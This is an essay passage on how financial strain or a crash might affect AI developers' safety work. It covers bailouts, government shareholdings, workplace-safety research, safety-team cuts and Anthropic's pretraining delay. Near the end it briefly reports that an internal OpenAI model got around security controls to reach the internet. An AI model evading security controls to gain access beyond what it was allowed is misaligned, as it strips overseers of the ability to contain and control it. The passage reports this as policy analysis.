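Governments rescue banks because even a healthy bank can fail if people expect it to. A bank must repay depositors on demand but lends their money for years, so it runs out of cash if they all withdraw at once. Its failure also hurts the banks that lent to it and the companies that can't pay wages from frozen accounts. An AI developer has no depositors, and if it failed, its customers could move to another model and other developers might gain. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that nothing in the technology industry is too big to fail.

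This is a good argument against rescuing a developer, but it doesn't apply to the firms that have financed one. In 2008 the American government rescued the insurer AIG, which also had almost no depositors, because banks had relied on its promises to cover their losses on mortgage bonds. Nvidia's guarantees to data centres are a little like those promises. If a developer's failure triggered enough of them, or ruined enough private credit funds, the government might end up paying the developer's creditors.

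General Motors and Chrysler got help in 2008 and 2009 for another reason. Hundreds of thousands of workers depended on them and their suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic employ only thousands, so the companies' supporters would more likely argue that America couldn't risk losing a leading developer while China was catching up.

At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she wanted an "ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" support for the company's infrastructure, ITPro's *'Governments should not pick winners or losers'* reported. Lenders wanted high interest rates to finance AI chips because nobody knew how long the chips would stay useful. Friar said federal guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to SpaceDaily's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025).

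If a federal guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9% to 5%, the company would save $4 billion a year, but taxpayers would take on the risk that justified the higher rate.

Friar withdrew the idea that night, saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). She wrote that she had meant that government and industry should build up the country's industrial capacity together. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. Administration officials told Bloomberg that there were no plans to consider a backstop (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

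Senator Warren wasn't satisfied, and wrote to OpenAI that it seemed to be "laying the groundwork" for guarantees. She cited a letter the company had sent to the White House nine days before Friar spoke. The letter did ask for federal loans and guarantees, but for manufacturers of things such as grid equipment, which roughly matches the distinction Altman drew. That distinction might not hold in a crash, since a guarantee for a data centre's suppliers would also help the data centre.

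Officials could attach safety conditions to any rescue, and a desperate company would accept terms it would have fought in court a year earlier. But it would then want to escape them. In 2009 Congress limited executives' pay at banks that had taken public money, and ten of the largest repaid $68 billion that June. An AI developer could also repay its rescue money once investors returned, so legislators who wanted lasting safety rules would have to put them in a separate law.

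### Governments as shareholders

Ramzanali opposes bailouts but says that if the government does help companies, the public should get something in return, such as shares. Government stakes in AI companies are now being discussed even without a crash. In July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving the American government 5% of the company, as political pressure on it grew, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Under Altman's proposal, all the leading AI companies would have given 5% to American sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

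The case for government shareholding is that the public would share the gains if AI made a few companies enormously rich, and that the state should profit from a company's recovery if it took the risk of saving it. The US government lost over $10 billion on General Motors even with shares, and would have lost far more without them. Shares can also provide information about a company, particularly if the government has a seat on the board.

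Government stakes don't have to bring any influence over a company. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. A 5% stake in an AI developer on similar terms would give officials no new access to its safety tests, but it would give the Treasury a reason to dislike rules that reduced profits. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes the potential conflict between owning a company and regulating it.

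The rescues of 2008 and 2009 are a partial test of whether a government regulates a company less strictly after rescuing it. The US government owned 61% of General Motors (GM) after its bankruptcy. In April 2010 the road safety regulator fined GM's rival Toyota $16.4 million, the legal maximum, for a slow recall. That year the regulator's staff decided against a formal investigation of GM cars whose airbags hadn't opened. GM recalled the cars for faulty ignition switches in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. A compensation fund linked the switches to 124 deaths.

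Despite the suspicious timing, public ownership may not explain the regulator's inaction. The same regulator had declined to investigate in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, and a later audit blamed weak data analysis. In 2011, while the Treasury held about a third of GM, the company also agreed to a plan that nearly doubled fuel economy standards. Public ownership might have made that agreement easier to reach.

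In 2014 Britain's financial regulator fined the Royal Bank of Scotland £217 million for its traders' attempts to manipulate currency prices, even though the government owned over 80% of the bank. The Treasury received the fine and also owned most of the bank, so the penalty had little effect on anyone except the minority shareholders. Political pressure was more visible at the top of the regulator. In July 2015 George Osborne, the finance minister, declined to renew the contract of its chief executive, Martin Wheatley, who had a reputation for toughness. The government began selling its RBS shares a few weeks later. Osborne had other motives, such as keeping HSBC from moving its headquarters abroad, so this is at best weak evidence that the government's stake in RBS influenced his decision.

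*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) provides better evidence by comparing many American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, some public and some private, under the same law. Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to break clean air rules, and the public ones that did were about 20% less likely to pay a fine. This is a fairly strong sign that regulators go easier on public bodies, but most of these belonged entirely to local governments, which can't go bankrupt as easily as companies and whose taxpayers bear the fines. A 5% government stake would probably have a much weaker effect.

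If a government owned AI shares, it could put them in a separate fund with no authority over the agency that tests models. Britain created a company in 2008 to hold its bank shares at arm's length. A separate fund wouldn't remove the government's interest in a high share price, but a government can have that interest without owning shares, as California already does through its income tax.

### What happens to safety when money is short

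The best-known evidence on financial strain and safety comes from factories, mines, warehouses and other workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records from American workplaces to their parent companies' accounts from 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself across years and allowed for changes that affected its whole industry or state.

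When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the next year rose by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for a day rose by 6.5%. These effects are larger than earlier estimates of how much safety inspections with fines reduce injuries. Debt predicted injuries for at least two years afterwards, but injuries didn't rise before debt did, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing.

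Badly run companies might still have both more debt and more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in oil prices. For each event, they matched workplaces of affected companies with similar workplaces of unaffected ones. If injuries fell from 50 to 44 at the affected companies' workplaces and from 50 to 48 at the others, the estimated effect of the change in cash flow would be four fewer injuries.

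Across the three events, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%, with stronger effects at companies with more debt. The three events affected different companies, so any other explanation would have to produce the same pattern three times by coincidence. In ordinary years, however, cash flow had no clear link with injuries once the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time.

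Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. A company saves money now by postponing maintenance or training, and an accident may not follow for years, if at all. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which federal investigators attributed partly to a decision not to replace a worn valve. The benefits of testing an AI model for rare and dangerous behaviour are also slow to arrive and hard to measure.

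Lenders can add to the pressure. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) compared companies that barely broke a condition in a loan agreement, which lets lenders demand changes, with companies that barely met it. Injuries and illnesses rose after a breach, especially where unions were less active. AI developers have few unions, so their safety staff depend more on whistleblower laws and on being able to find another job, which is harder in a slump.

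Booms can be dangerous too. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose substantially when metal prices did. At higher prices, each hour a mine stopped for safety cost it more in lost sales. When mines received extra cash without a higher price for their metal, injuries fell. Higher prices also brought in more cash, but the pressure to keep producing outweighed its benefit to safety.

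OpenAI's safety team had a similar experience during the AI boom. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Jan Leike, the team's departing co-leader, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Based on the mining evidence, a crash might improve safety by giving developers less reason to hurry.

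That depends on whether a struggling developer sees its next model as one more product or as its last chance. A mine can dig less and wait when prices are low, but a developer that has to impress investors before its money runs out might hurry more in a slump than it did in the boom, and it would have less money for testing.

### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

The technology industry went through a milder slump in 2022, when interest rates rose and shares fell. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team that September, shortly before it laid off 11,000 people. In March 2023 Microsoft dismissed the last members of an ethics and society team that had numbered about 30 in 2020, though it kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI. Twitter dissolved a team that studied bias in its algorithms. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that Twitter, by then called X, had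 cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% after Elon Musk bought it, and its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55.

Twitter fits Cohn and Wardlaw's findings best, because Musk's purchase had left it with about $13 billion of debt. But Musk also disagreed with much of what the staff did, and he cut the rest of the company even more deeply. Meta and Microsoft were not short of money. Meta made a profit of $23 billion in 2022, a bad year for the company, and Microsoft made far more. Investors wanted lower costs, and teams that mainly advised against doing things were easy to cut.

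These cases provide little evidence of whether closing safety teams caused harm, because nobody measured what the teams would have prevented. They suggest that safety staff can lose their jobs long before a company runs short of cash. Teams that do legally required work are safer from cuts. A company that must publish a framework under SB 53 needs somebody to write and follow it, though it could comply with fewer people and a vaguer framework.

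### Could a company short of cash delay a model?

Anthropic's delay of its next model appears to be the most expensive safety decision a developer has announced. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing models to security, monitoring and alignment (making models behave as intended). The company may extend the delay if its progress by January is too slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

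Anthropic could afford this. It had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That cash would cover more than fifty years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, but the computing Anthropic has promised to buy would use it up far sooner. Karpf (2026) had already pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the company calling for a slower race was winning it.

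It is also uncertain how much the pause cost Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the company had finished one round of pretraining and would use the chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic could also use idle chips to serve paying customers. Another commenter counted moving researchers to safety work among Anthropic's costly actions, which seems right, since those researchers can't develop new models in the meantime. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

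The calculation would be different for a developer short of cash. Suppose it has $6 billion, loses $1 billion a month, and expects to finish a new model in four months and use it to raise money a month later. A six-week delay would push the fundraising to about two weeks after the money ran out. The developer could lay off staff to make its cash last longer, but they would probably include some of the people whose work the delay was meant to allow. It could also borrow, but the lender might forbid any further delay.

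A company can slow down even while it is losing money, as OpenAI did. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. OpenAI was losing about $5 billion every six weeks that quarter, on an adjusted basis. But investors were still willing to fund it, and it was responding to an incident it could hardly ignore. A precaution taken without an incident, like Anthropic's, would be much easier to drop.

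Anthropic's structure gives its managers some protection from shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must by law balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally chooses most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Shareholders who disliked a delay could do little except sell. The structure gives managers less protection from lenders, who can write conditions into a loan, and in a bankruptcy creditors' claims would come ahead of everything the trust was set up to protect.

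Even with these advantages, Anthropic had told investors in October that it wouldn't slow down alone, as Mowshowitz read its filing, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI. It delayed the model a month later. Either its managers had changed their minds or they thought a six-week delay would do the company little harm.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. A crash would strengthen his point, because voluntary delays would come mainly from the companies that could best afford them.

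Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Lifland estimates that even this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it. Because the law would bind every American developer, one that was short of cash could obey it without falling behind its American rivals, but it would still have to pay its staff and chip suppliers while it waited.
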